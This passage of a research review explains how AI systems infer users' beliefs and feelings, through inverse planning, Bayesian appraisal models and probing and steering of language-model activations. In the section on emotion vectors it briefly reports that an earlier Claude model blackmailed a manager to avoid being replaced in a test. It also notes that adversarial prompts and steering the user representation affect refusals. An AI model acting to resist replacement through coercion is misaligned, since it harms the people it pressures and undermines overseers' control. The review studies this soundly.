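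Understanding people does not make anyone kind. Grice points out that two people can cooperate to mend a car while each plans to drive off and leave the other stranded. A passer-by who knew that the garage was closed could still mention the garage and let the driver conclude that it was open. Similarly, a rival who recognised the user's fear might use this accurate affective theory of mind to frighten her more, by telling her, "I'd hate to go in there without slides."

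### Feeling empathy and showing it

People who want to help may still fail to show that they have understood. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2026), in *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication*, asked 968 American adults to support someone in distress, played by the language model GPT-4o. Each participant had three text conversations, each about four minutes long, with characters who had, for example, lost a job or a parent. Participants rated their general empathy beforehand and their performance after each conversation.

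GPT-4o also scored what they wrote. It gave credit for encouraging the other person to say more, acknowledging their feelings and showing understanding. It took off points for giving unsolicited advice, turning the conversation to oneself and dismissing feelings.

Participants' general empathy explained at most 0.4% of the variation in their scores. After the conversations, 87% said they had shown understanding "quite a bit" or "very much", but GPT-4o judged that only 9% had done so effectively. The size of that gap depends on how strict the scoring was. People who thought they had empathised more scored hardly any better, which is more informative than the gap, although a strong correlation was unlikely because so many rated themselves highly.

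Kumar and colleagues also randomly assigned participants to receive no training, two short videos, feedback from an AI coach, or both. The coach raised scores by 0.98 standard deviations, the videos by 0.55 and the combination by 1.26. The coach taught people how to express empathy and didn't try to make them feel more of it, so many of them had probably lacked the right words. The coach and the scoring both used GPT-4o and the same criteria, so some of the gain may only reflect what the scoring rewarded. But when 150 other people compared pairs of conversations, their rankings correlated at 0.75 with GPT-4o's scores. These judges were onlookers, however, and nobody in the study was comforting a real person.

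The study measured how much empathy participants said they felt, and didn't test whether they had correctly inferred the characters' feelings. But the inference was easy because the characters described their troubles and emotions openly, so most of the failures probably came later, when participants were deciding what to say. For example, someone who wrote "You just need to move on" presumably knew that the character was upset.

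## How a program can infer beliefs and feelings from behaviour

Unlike the characters in Kumar and colleagues' study, the user who writes "It's fine" doesn't describe her feelings openly, so a program would have to infer her fear from what happened to her, what she does and the little she says. One way is to give the program a model of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, then run the model backwards, from an action to the beliefs and desires that probably caused it. Psychologists developed this method, called inverse planning, mainly to explain how people understand each other, but some AI systems now use it too.

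### Running a model of action backwards

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) set out the general method. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extended it to people who may be wrong about the world. In the 2017 paper's main example, a hungry student leaves his office to find lunch. Korean, Lebanese and Mexican food trucks sometimes come to campus, but there are only two parking spots. He can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building blocks his view of the far one. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, sees the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one.

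People who watch this conclude that he wanted Mexican food most and wrongly thought the Mexican truck was probably round the corner. A program that assumed people want whatever they walk towards could not conclude this, because the Mexican truck never appears.

The inverse planning program starts with a model of the student. The model specifies what he can see from each place, how he changes his beliefs when he sees something new, and how he chooses what to do. Each truck has a utility, a number for how much he wants to eat there, and each step he takes has a small cost. The probability that he takes action *a*, given beliefs *b* and desires *d*, is

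P(a | b, d) ∝ exp(β × U(a)),

where ∝ means "is proportional to" and U(a) is the utility he can expect from the action, given what he believes. The number β sets how reliably he picks the best action. At zero he acts at random. At 2.5, the value that best fitted people's judgements, he is about 12 times as likely to take one action as another that is worse by one unit of utility.

Bayes' rule then turns this round:

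P(b, d | a) ∝ P(a | b, d) × P(b, d).

The last term is the prior, the probability of each combination of beliefs and desires before the student moved. The program multiplies it by the probability of what he did given that combination, then scales the results to add up to 1. Walking past the Korean truck would waste effort if he liked Korean food best, and turning back would make no sense if he preferred Lebanese. Both moves are likely if he wanted Mexican food and thought he might find it round the corner. The program has to infer the belief and the desire together, because someone who badly wants Mexican food but doubts it is there can take the same walk as someone who only mildly prefers it but is confident of finding it.

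Baker and colleagues compared the program's answers with those of 16 people who watched 73 animated scenes of this kind. The correlation was 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. For a version that assumed the student always knew which trucks were there, the correlation was 0.72 for desires, and its answers about his beliefs were unrelated to people's judgements. But a simple rule based on the direction the student walked in, with weights fitted to the ratings, did about as well as inverse planning on beliefs (0.77) and worse only on desires (0.62).

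A second experiment separated the two methods more clearly. Participants watched someone search for food carts that were hidden from the participants' view, and judged where each cart stood. The predictions from inverse planning correlated with their answers at 0.91, and those from the walking rule at 0.61. People seem to have located the carts by working out what the searcher must have seen, even though the question wasn't about his mind.

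### From beliefs to feelings

To predict a feeling, the program must also estimate P(*e* | *b*, *d*, event), the probability that a person with beliefs *b* and desires *d* will feel emotion *e* in response to an event. This step models appraisal, the person's evaluation of the event against their goals and beliefs.

Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2015), in *Affective cognition*, studied how observers judge someone's feelings in a simple game. A cartoon character spins a wheel with three cash prizes, and observers rate how he feels about the result. The researchers tested seven features of the outcome as predictors. Three accounted for most of the ratings: the amount he won, how far it was above or below what he could expect from the wheel, and the size of that gap regardless of direction. Observers expected disappointment to affect him more than a pleasant surprise. The researchers estimated that,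 apart from the effect of the amount won, a dollar below expectation lowered his rated happiness about 2.4 times as much as a dollar above raised it.

Observers could also infer an unseen prize from the character's emotions. Their guesses correlated at 0.81 with predictions calculated by applying Bayes' rule to the first group's ratings.

Emotions also affect what people say and how they look, so a program can add these cues with another use of Bayes' rule:

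P(e | b, d, event, cue) ∝ P(cue | e) × P(e | b, d, event).

Ong and colleagues tested an equivalent formula by pairing prizes at random with facial expressions. Predictions that combined the two correlated with observers' ratings at 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the face alone and 0.69 for the prize alone. When one-word exclamations replaced the faces, the correlations were 0.73 for the combination, 0.57 for the word alone and 0.67 for the prize alone.

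The formula wrongly predicted how observers would interpret the exclamation "dang". Observers rated the character's happiness at 2.66 out of 9 when they saw only the word, and at 8.18 when they saw only one large win. According to the formula, adding an unhappy word to the win should lower the rating, but observers who saw both gave 8.75, perhaps because they took "dang" as a joke or an exaggeration. The formula assumes that a cue depends only on the emotion, but the words people use often depend on the situation too.

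Another limitation of the wheel game is that the player makes no choices, so everyone who wins $60 on the same wheel gets the same prediction. Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2023), in *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind*, added choices by using "Split or Steal", the final round of a British game show. Two players secretly choose whether to split a pot of money or steal it. If both split, they get half each. If only one steals, that player takes everything, and if both steal, neither gets anything. If Bella steals, Arthur gets nothing whatever he chooses, but observers expect him to feel more envy and contempt if he chose to split, and more guilt if he also tried to steal.

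The researchers' program first uses Arthur's choice to infer what he expected Bella to do and how much he cares about money, ending up behind her, taking more than his share and what viewers will think of him. It then calculates how well the result satisfies each of these concerns, how it differs from what he expected, and what would have happened if he or Bella had chosen differently. Finally, it converts 19 such numbers into intensities for 20 emotions, using weights fitted to the predictions of 554 observers.

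Houlihan and colleagues tested the program on predictions by another 1,512 observers about 20 invented players, each with a photograph and a short description. Agreement was 0.854, where 1 means identical ratings. It fell to 0.762 when they removed inverse planning (the inference from the player's choice), and to 0.663 when they removed every concern except money. The program could therefore predict much of what observers said without inverse planning, which mattered far more for differences between individuals. For example, observers thought that a software engineer would feel more envy than a city council member after the same betrayal. Agreement on such differences was 0.439 for the full program and 0.089 without inverse planning.

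All these figures measure agreement with observers. Nobody checked how real players felt, and Houlihan and colleagues point out that people make systematic errors when they predict emotions. A program that matched observers perfectly would repeat those errors. The researchers cite one comparison with self-reported feelings, in which a simple classifier picked the right emotion from 14 choices for 51% of 6,000 real events. But the classifier started from human ratings of 25 appraisals, which an assistant would have to work out for itself. The game-show study also left out hope and fear because they concern events that are still uncertain, yet fear is the emotion that matters most for the user with the missing slides.

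### The missing slides in numbers

Suppose the user also asks the assistant to help her rebuild her slides. The assistant knows about the backup and has to work out what she believes and feels. To keep the example short, we assume she wants the slides for her interview and believes either that they are lost or that they will turn up. The probabilities below are invented.

Before her request, the assistant gives a probability of 0.7 to her believing that the slides are lost. She would ask to rebuild them with probability 0.6 if she believed this, and 0.02 if she didn't. After the request, the probability that she believes it is

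(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.02 × 0.3) = 0.420 / 0.426 = 0.986.

Next comes the feeling. Say that the probability of distress is 0.8 if she believes the slides are lost and 0.1 otherwise. Weighting each figure by the probability of the belief gives

0.8 × 0.986 + 0.1 × 0.014 = 0.79.

Then she writes, "It's fine." People say this more often when they are calm, so let its probability be 0.3 if she is distressed and 0.6 if she isn't. The probability of distress falls to

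(0.3 × 0.79) / (0.3 × 0.79 + 0.6 × 0.21) = 0.65.

Someone who saw only the words would start from a general guess about how often users are distressed. If that guess was 0.3, the same calculation would put the probability of distress at 0.09 / 0.51, or about 0.18. Both readers treat "It's fine" as equally strong evidence of calm, but they disagree because one also knows about the interview, the missing file and the request.

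If the assistant made the mistake that children make about Little Red Riding Hood, and used its own knowledge that the slides are safe in place of the user's belief, it would start from a 0.1 probability of distress and end at 0.05. An assistant that knew this user says "It's fine" whatever she feels would give those words the same probability whether or not she was distressed, so its estimate would stay at 0.79.

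### Hand-written rules and learned predictors

Programmers can also write the reasoning out by hand, as they do for belief-desire-intention agents. These programs follow the philosopher Michael Bratman's account of how people form plans and stick to them. Such an agent keeps lists of its beliefs, desires and intentions (the goals it has committed to). It updates its beliefs when new information arrives, chooses a goal, and selects a plan that suits the circumstances from a library. It then follows that plan until it reaches the goal or the goal becomes impossible.

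The lists describe the agent itself, but a programmer can add a second set for the user, with rules for filling them in. The programmer might write one rule that a user who reports a missing file and hasn't opened the backup believes the file is lost, and another that people fear losing what they will soon need. Anyone can read these rules and correct them. But they usually give a yes or no where the calculation above gave 0.986 or 0.65, and they don't cover situations the programmer didn't foresee. Houlihan and colleagues point out that hand-written appraisal rules have a similar weakness, because they work only for emotions that somebody has already defined.

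At the other extreme, a neural network can learn to predict behaviour without a built-in theory of beliefs and desires. *Machine Theory of Mind* (Rabinowitz et al., 2018) describes one such network, ToMnet, which learned from recordings of simple artificial agents moving around a grid to collect coloured objects. One part of the network summarised an agent's behaviour in earlier episodes, another summarised its behaviour so far in the current one, and a third used both summaries to predict the agent's next moves.

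The researchers tested ToMnet on a version of the Sally-Anne task. The agents could see only nearby squares, and the objects sometimes changed places while an agent was on its way. If this happened out of its sight, the agent kept heading for the old location, and ToMnet predicted that it would. ToMnet had learned from behaviour alone to allow for agents' false beliefs, at least in this small world.

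Julian Jara-Ettinger, a co-author of the food truck study, pointed out in *Theory of mind as inverse reinforcement learning* (2019) that ToMnet needed 32 million samples. A child who saw one every ten seconds, twelve hours a day, would take about 20 years to see that many. Inverse planning needs far fewer, partly because its designers supply the theory in advance.

A correct prediction also doesn't show how the network made it. *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (2025) repeats a common worry that neural networks solve these tasks by shortcuts. ToMnet, for example, could have learned that agents ignore changes beyond a certain distance. Frith, Morton and Leslie suspected that some autistic children used a similar rule to pass false belief tasks. ToMnet also didn't deal with feelings. Langley and colleagues wrote in 2022 that AI research had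 mostly modelled separate components of theory of mind, perhaps because these are easier to model.

### Where the inference breaks down

Inverse planning takes more computation as the number of possible beliefs grows. In the food cart experiment, there were 24 possible worlds, because three carts can stand in six arrangements and two of them could each be open or closed. Twenty yes-or-no facts would give more than a million possible worlds, and a person could assign any combination of probabilities to them. The program also has to work out how a person would act under each combination of beliefs and desires it considers.

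Baker and colleagues accept that planning perfectly under uncertainty is intractable in general, although approximate methods can handle problems with millions of states. They suggest that people may save effort by alternating, using a guess about someone's desires to improve a guess about their beliefs and then the reverse. In conversation, a program also isn't given a list of the possibilities. If it considers only whether the user thinks her slides are lost, it can't discover that she is upset about something else.

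The method also depends on assumptions about how rational people are. Baker and colleagues created 78 scenes but excluded five from their analysis because the student's behaviour in them didn't fit a rational agent. An assistant can't exclude users who behave irrationally. The number β allows for random slips, but people also make predictable mistakes. A panicking user might ask to rebuild her slides straight away even if she thought they would probably turn up. If the probability of her doing so were 0.3 rather than 0.02, her request would raise the probability that she believes the slides are lost to only 0.82. Ong and colleagues suggest treating emotions as causes of actions that otherwise look irrational. Her request would then be direct evidence of panic as well as evidence about her belief.

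More data can't solve every problem of this kind. Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved in 2018 that behaviour alone can't determine what someone wants if the observer also has to learn how rationally they act. Suppose a woman chooses tea over coffee every morning. Here are three explanations:

| What she wants | How she chooses | What she will choose |
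|---|---|---|
| Tea | She takes what she wants most | Tea |
| Coffee | She takes what she wants least | Tea |
| Neither in particular | She says "tea" out of habit | Tea |

The second explanation is absurd, but it fits every morning's choice as well as the first does. Observing another thousand mornings would not help to decide between them, because Bayes' rule would multiply the probability of each by the same factor.

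The same argument applies to any behaviour. If R is a person's preferences and *p* is her way of turning preferences into actions, her behaviour is p(R). Suppose a different way of choosing, *q*, reverses all preferences and then applies *p*. Someone with the opposite preferences, −R, who chose by *q* would behave identically, since q(−R) = p(R). Similarly, reversing the signs of both β and U(a) in the food truck formula leaves every probability unchanged.

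Mindermann and Armstrong show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem. The description of *q* is barely longer than that of *p*, because it adds only an instruction to reverse the preferences. A true account of a real person would also have to describe all her biases and lapses, so a false account could easily be simpler. A program that acted on the false account might serve her very badly by her own standards.

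This matters less if the program only has to predict what she will do. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a blog post on the result, compares it with two physical theories that make identical predictions, where it makes no practical difference which one is chosen. With preferences the choice matters, because a helper who accepted the second explanation would bring the woman coffee.

Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that the program needs "normative" assumptions that it can't get from observation. One such assumption in inverse planning is that β is positive, which means that people tend to choose what they want. Reading the woman's face also requires an assumption, since a smile when the tea arrives is evidence that she wanted it only if people smile when they get what they want. People make these assumptions about each other all the time and are often right, so the proof doesn't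 rule out useful guesses about preferences. But the program's designers have to build the assumptions in or let it learn them from what people say and write about themselves.

### Combining inverse planning with language models

Language models could help with some of these problems because they learn from a great deal of writing about ordinary life. Nobody has to write down in advance that a person who believes her slides are lost might ask to rebuild them. A language model can suggest that possibility and estimate how likely it is, and a separate program can apply Bayes' rule. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of 19 methods, distinguishes systems that only prompt a language model to reason about minds from systems that build an explicit model of the person. It describes a trend towards combining the two, for example by having a neural network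 generate an answer and a symbolic program check it.

*Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025) describes one such system. It keeps the structure of inverse planning, but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be for a person with a given goal and belief. It also represents beliefs more compactly, by storing separate probabilities for each object's location. With ten objects and five possible places for each, there are nearly ten million arrangements but only 50 such probabilities. However, separate probabilities can't represent connections between objects. For example, if the user's notes were in the same folder as her slides, finding the notes gone should make her more worried about the slides.

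In practice, the system selects the explanation that makes the whole series of actions most likely. This is enough to answer a test question, but an assistant should also check how close the second-best explanation was. If the two were almost equally likely, it would do better to ask the user. The language model's estimates could also be systematically wrong, because they reflect how often people write about an action, which may differ from how often they do it.

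*Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models for Grounded Theory-of-Mind Reasoning On-The-Fly* (2025) uses language to construct a model of a rational agent for the situation at hand, so a programmer does not have to prepare one for every kind of problem. The model still assumes that people act rationally, so their predictable mistakes remain a problem.

Explicit records also make it easier to correct a mistake about a user. In *ToM4AI 2026* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2026), a collection of workshop papers, Jisu Kim, Mahimul Islam and Ashok Goel describe an addition to SAMI, a program that introduces students with shared interests to each other. SAMI has served more than 11,000 users over ten semesters of an online master's course at Georgia Tech, and users often asked for corrections. If a student writes that he works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, SAMI's language model may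 record Seoul as his current home. When he objects, the new component traces the error to the step that extracted the location, replaces the entry and tells him what went wrong. This example concerns a fact about the student, but an assistant that kept a similar record of a user's beliefs or feelings could correct it in the same way if she replied that she was busy, not upset.

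## How language models represent what a user believes and feels

An inverse planning program stores its estimates under labels its designers chose, so anyone can look up the probability that the user thinks her slides are lost. A language model's activations have no such labels, so if the model keeps track of what she believes or feels, researchers have to find out where and in what form.

### Probes and steering

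A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on a network's activations. For the slides example, they would record activations from many conversations of both kinds, with and without a user who has seen the backup, and look for a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The usual formula is

P(she has seen it) = σ(w · x + b),

where *x* is the list of activations and *w* is a list of weights. The product w · x multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, *b* is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. The weights also define a direction: shifting the activations along it pushes the probe's answer towards yes. The researchers then test the probe on conversations they left out of its training.

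A probe can score well because the answer is easy to get from the text. *How High Is 0.6?* (Garg, 2026) recommends comparing each probe with a "floor", the score that a simple classifier reaches from the input alone. Earlier researchers had trained probes to predict the location of named places from the activations of two Llama-2 models. For places around the world, the probes explained 88% and 91% of the variation, well above a floor of 61% from the names' spelling. For places in New York City, they explained only 22% and 36%. Spelling alone explained 33%, plausibly because many of the names include boroughs or numbers. The New York probes are therefore poor evidence that the models contain a map of the city.

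Even if the network has worked something out, it may not use it. A probe could probably detect whether the user's message ended with a full stop, and this might make no difference to the reply. Steering tests for use. Researchers add a direction *v* to the activations while the model is running,

x′ = x + αv,

where α sets the strength. If adding the direction for "she has seen the backup" stops the model from telling her about it, the model probably uses that information. Researchers should also try random directions of the same size, because a hard enough push in any direction can change what a model writes. Alternatively, they can copy activations from one input's run into another's, which has the advantage that the network produced the inserted numbers itself.

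### Separating a character's belief from the facts

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed and steered language models using stories from BigToM, a set of theory of mind questions. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A co-worker swaps the oat milk for almond milk, and Noor either sees this or doesn't. The researchers paired each story with a statement such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk." They trained some probes to detect whether the statement was true and others to detect whether the story's main character believed it. The probes used the activations of attention heads, the parts of a network that bring information from earlier tokens to later ones.

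In Mistral-7B, a small open model, many attention heads carried information about whether the statement was true. For whether Noor believed it, linear probes on most heads did no better than guessing, but probes on a group of heads in the middle layers were more than 80% accurate. Noor believes the true statement if she saw the swap and the false one if she didn't. No weighted sum of "she saw it" and "it is true" gives that answer, so the network must have combined the two, at least partly, before a linear probe could read the result.

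The researchers then steered the model along several directions and asked what Noor believed. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Steering | She saw the swap | She didn't see it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Towards "she believes this" | 96 | 30 | 29 |
| Away from "this is true" | 84 | 49 | 41 |
| Towards "she believes this and it is false" | 85 | 66 | 58 |

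Zhu and colleagues steered the model along the direction that probes had used to read Noor's belief, but this had no effect. They suggest that a stronger signal about the facts overwhelmed the signal for her belief. Accuracy on her false beliefs doubled only when they strengthened the belief signal and weakened the factual one at the same time.

Results for a second model, DeepSeek-7B, are less convincing. The same kind of steering raised accuracy on false beliefs from 47% to 74% but lowered it on true beliefs from 73% to 63%. The share of stories the model got right in both versions rose only from 37% to 38%, so steering mostly replaced one set of mistakes with another.

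In Mistral-7B, the direction found with these questions also helped with related ones. When the model had to predict what a character with a false belief would do, accuracy rose from 30% to 40%. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the probing to models that process video and found that activations formed separate clusters according to what was true and what the character believed.

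### Looking up who knows what

Steering can show that a belief signal matters without showing how the network computed it. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced the computation in three open models, giving the most detail for Llama-3-70B, which has 80 layers. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer, then Carla fills another with coffee. The model has to identify what Carla believes her container holds, which it does in four steps.

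1. The network gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, a pattern in the activations that marks it as the first or second of its kind. Bob, his container and the beer are each "first". Carla, her container and the coffee are each "second".
2. At the word "coffee", the network stores the IDs of Carla and her container beside the coffee's own ID. This binds character, object and state together.
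3. When the question arrives, the network copies the IDs of Carla and her container to the last token before the answer. Attention heads compare these copies with the IDs stored at each drink, and bring back the ID of the drink that matches, "second".
4. Between layers 52 and 56, the network looks back again, finds the drink marked "second" and retrieves the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call each of these retrievals a lookback. They suggest that training might produce lookbacks because a model processes a story before the question, so it is useful to store information where later tokens can retrieve it.

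Their best evidence comes from a wrong answer. They wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and pours tea, so the correct answer to the same question is "tea". They then copied the activations at the last token from the second story's run into the first's. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 test cases, because the activations already contained the word itself. When they copied them between layers 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At that stage, the activations contained only the ID "first", and the first drink in the original story was beer.

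The researchers also added sentences saying whether one character could see what the other did. Carla knows about the beer only if she can watch Bob, so the model should answer "unknown" if she can't. To test whether "unknown" would change to the name of the drink, they took activations from a story in which the character could see and copied them into one in which she couldn't. Copying the activations for the sentence about visibility changed the answer up to about layer 23, and copying those for the question and answer changed it from about layer 31. Between those layers, the answer changed only if they copied both. A lookup would behave this way, because it fails if the ID in one place no longer matches the ID in the other. Because the stories had only two characters, the researchers could not establish exactly what this lookup retrieves.

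This is good evidence that the models solve these stories systematically, but the stories are very simple. The researchers tested only examples that the model already answered correctly, and the prompt states who can see whom. Nobody swaps a drink in the main stories, so a character who misses something is ignorant of it but doesn't hold a false belief. Prakash and colleagues report that the mechanism also generalises to BigToM, the source of Noor's story. In the slides example, though, no sentence says that the user can't see the backup, so an assistant would have to infer this from her messages before it could look it up.

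### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most detailed study of feelings comes from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, reported directions for 171 emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each emotion word, they had the model write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that way. They ran the stories through the model and averaged the activations from the fiftieth token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. The vector for emotion *e* is

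v(e) = average activations for *e* − average activations across all emotions.

Subtracting the overall average removes what all the stories have in common. The researchers also removed the main patterns of variation in emotionally neutral text, since these could affect the measurements for reasons unrelated to emotion.

They then measured how closely the model's activations matched each vector on new text. In one message, a user says they have an interview for their dream job the next day and can't stop imagining how it could go wrong. The message doesn't contain the word "nervous", but the "nervous" vector was active just before the reply.

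To check that the emotion vectors were not merely responding to particular words, the researchers used messages that differed only in a number. One read, "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain," and activity along the vectors changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous. In another version, the user feels great after taking either 1,000 mg or a life-threatening 8,000 mg and asks for help getting more. In the model's later layers, the "terrified" vector was more active for the larger dose, including while the model was still processing the user's message.

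The user in this message feels wonderful, not terrified, because she doesn't realise she is in danger. The vector reflects how alarming the situation is, and anyone who took it as a measure of her feelings would make the mistake that children make about Little Red Riding Hood. Sofroniew and colleagues similarly argue that the activity reflects the model's assessment of the situation, not the emotion the speaker expresses.

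The overall arrangement of the vectors resembles human judgements of emotion. Psychologists often describe emotions by valence (how pleasant they are) and arousal (how intense they are). The vectors differed most along a dimension that correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of valence, and second most along one that correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) reports peak correlations with valence of 0.76 and 0.83 in two small open models. The correlations with arousal were less consistent and depended on which model had written the stories.

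The arrangement of emotion representations by valence is weak evidence of mentalising, because much of it is already present in the representations of individual words. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) repeated the analysis on Gemma 2 27B, a model that had not been trained as an assistant, and found that the arrangement had a correlation of 0.72 with valence. The correlation was already 0.48 in the fixed lists of numbers that represent individual tokens before the network processes their context. Neither replication included steering, which would test whether changing the representations changes the model's output.

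Sofroniew and colleagues changed Claude's behaviour by steering it with the vectors. They had the model choose between pairs of activities and converted its choices into Elo scores, the kind of rating used in chess. Steering with "blissful" while the model processed an activity raised that activity's score by 212 points on average, and "hostile" lowered it by 303. In another test, an earlier version of the model could blackmail a manager to avoid being replaced, and it did so 22% of the time without steering. Steering towards "desperate" increased the rate, and steering towards "calm" reduced it. The researchers call these effects "functional emotions" and stress that they don't imply the model feels anything. These experiments concern the assistant's own choices, so they don't show that the model uses a representation of what the user feels.

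### Whose emotion the vectors represent

Sofroniew and colleagues wrote eight messages that called for a reply in a different emotional tone, so that they could separate the user's emotion from the assistant's. In one, a user excitedly announces that they have put their entire retirement savings into a new cryptocurrency. The researchers compared the activity of the vectors at the end of each message with their activity just before the reply, and found a correlation of only 0.11. The correlation would probably be higher in ordinary conversations, because they chose messages for which the two emotions should differ.

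In all eight cases, the vector for "loving" was more active just before the reply than at the end of the user's message. Vector activity just before the reply correlated at 0.87 with activity during the reply, compared with 0.59 for activity at the end of the message. The same vectors seem to reflect the emotion in the user's words while the model processes them, and the tone of the reply just before the model writes it.

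If the vectors switch to the assistant's tone, the model might represent the user's emotion somewhere else. The researchers generated dialogues in which a human and an AI assistant each had a randomly chosen emotion, then extracted new vectors for each person's emotion during each person's turns. They found two kinds:

| | During the human's turn | During the assistant's turn |
|---|---|---|
| Human's emotion | Present speaker | Other speaker |
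| Assistant's emotion | Other speaker | Present speaker |

The two sets of present-speaker vectors were very similar, and so were the two sets of other-speaker vectors. But for the same emotion, the present-speaker and other-speaker vectors were nearly orthogonal (at right angles), so increasing one barely changes the reading along the other. The model can therefore represent a frightened user and a calm assistant at the same time.

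The model seems to use one set of these vectors for whoever is speaking and another for the other person, and neither set is specific to the user. When the researchers replaced "Human" and "Assistant" with generic names, they found nearly the same vectors. The vectors for the other person also seem to partly reflect how the current speaker might react, so they don't represent only the other person's feelings.

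The researchers also looked for a persistent record of a character's emotion that would stay active even when the character was talking about something else. They trained a classifier to recognise 15 emotions from dialogues in which characters expressed their feelings, hid them or discussed unrelated subjects. On dialogues it hadn't seen, it was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% of the time for characters discussing a neutral topic. Random guessing would be right about 7% of the time. But the classifier's readings were weak on ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest readings contained little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the generated dialogues.

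The model still seems able to keep track of feelings. In another test, it read a text in which two people had different emotions and were each mentioned again later. At a word such as "her", the vector for that person's emotion became active again in the later layers. The model apparently retrieves an emotion when it becomes relevant, much as the models in Prakash and colleagues' study look up a drink. Sofroniew and colleagues suggest that any lasting record is either implicit in the information that attention can retrieve or stored in a form that a linear probe can't read.

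The model's representation of a user's feelings is therefore more temporary than a running record of her mood. Suppose the assistant has correctly inferred the fear behind "It's fine." While it processes her message, the present-speaker vector for fear might be active. While it writes a reassuring reply, the present-speaker vectors would reflect the reassurance, and her fear would be more likely to appear along the other-speaker vector. If the conversation then turned to fonts, neither might show any fear, although the model could retrieve it later. A developer who monitored only the original "afraid" vector could miss her fear, or mistake the assistant's alarm for it.

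The researchers also found a representation of "deflected" emotion, which is active when, for example, a character stays outwardly calm in a situation that would normally make them angry. This finding is the closest to the case of a user saying "It's fine", but a model can respond to signs of concealment without identifying what a particular user is concealing.

### A possible link between beliefs and emotions

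Chulo and Joshi (2026), in *Decomposing Theory of Mind*, argue that emotional processing helps a model to work out beliefs. They used short first-person accounts of 45 mental activities, such as questioning an assumption or identifying an emotion, to train probes for each activity. They then steered Gemma-3-4B, a small model, towards correct answers on 1,000 false belief questions from BigToM, which raised its accuracy from 32.5% to 46.7%. After steering, probes for several emotional activities responded in more layers, while probes for some analytical ones responded in fewer.

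The questions had two possible answers, so even the higher score is below the 50% expected from guessing. Steering corrected 217 answers, but the net gain was only 142, so it must also have made about 75 correct answers wrong. The steering vectors came from the same kind of BigToM question as the test, so they may reflect the format of the questions as well as beliefs.

The abstract and the main text also give different average increases. The abstract gives 2.23 layers for perceiving emotion and 2.20 for valuing it, but the main text gives 1.73 and 0.85.

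Chulo and Joshi write that emotional activity "mediated" the improvement, but their evidence is only a correlation. Steering changed the answers and the probe readings together, so the emotional activity could be a side effect. They could test their explanation by applying the same steering while suppressing the emotional activity, and checking whether the improvement disappeared.

### A model's picture of its user

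In 2024, Chen and colleagues looked for more lasting information about the user. They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from Llama-2-Chat's activations. The probes were right 94% to 98% of the time, which they took as evidence that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal model of its user. They also displayed the readings on a dashboard next to the conversation, where users could change them.

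As a baseline, Garg trained a classifier that counted words and short runs of letters in the conversations. Its accuracy was 92% to 98%, about the same as the probes'. Language models playing users with particular attributes had written the conversations, and the wording revealed those attributes. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by one model and tested it on those written by another, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%, so it had partly learned the first model's style. The probes' scores therefore neither prove nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

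*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses prompts that make a model state its guesses about a user. In its tests, the user mentions something about themselves, such as lifting weights at the gym, and asks for the fact box of an imaginary Wikipedia article about them. The model has to fill in fields such as gender and occupation, and researchers can trace each answer back through the network. The paper calls this set-up "relatively contrived".

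In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) used about 27,000 real chatbot conversations and about 31,000 adversarial prompts, which are designed to get past a model's safeguards. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user behind each text and recorded the probabilities it gave to the answers. Then they compressed its activations for that text into 128 numbers and inserted them into a second copy of the model. The second copy received the questions but not the text, so it could match the first copy's answers only if the 128 numbers carried the necessary information about the user.

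The compressed version also made the model's representation of the user easier to change. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering with it changed 78% of answers about the user to a chosen alternative, such as from male to female. Ordinary steering changed 21%, and a random direction 13%. But the method wasn't very precise, as it also changed 37% of answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues also found direct evidence that a model's representation of its user can affect how it responds to them. When they changed the representation of the user's intentions, this affected whether the model refused the same harmful request.

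Their results also support Garg's concern about artificial conversations. Probes trained on prompts that openly signalled the user's attributes scored 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but only 0.43 on natural conversations. Probes trained on natural conversations scored about 0.70 on such conversations.

All these scores on natural conversations measure agreement with the model's own answers, because Holmov and colleagues were studying the model's assumptions about a user rather than the user's actual attributes. A probe could read the model's guess perfectly even if the guess was wrong. The attributes they studied, such as education and trust in AI, also tend to change slowly, whereas the belief and fear of the user with the missing slides could disappear quickly.

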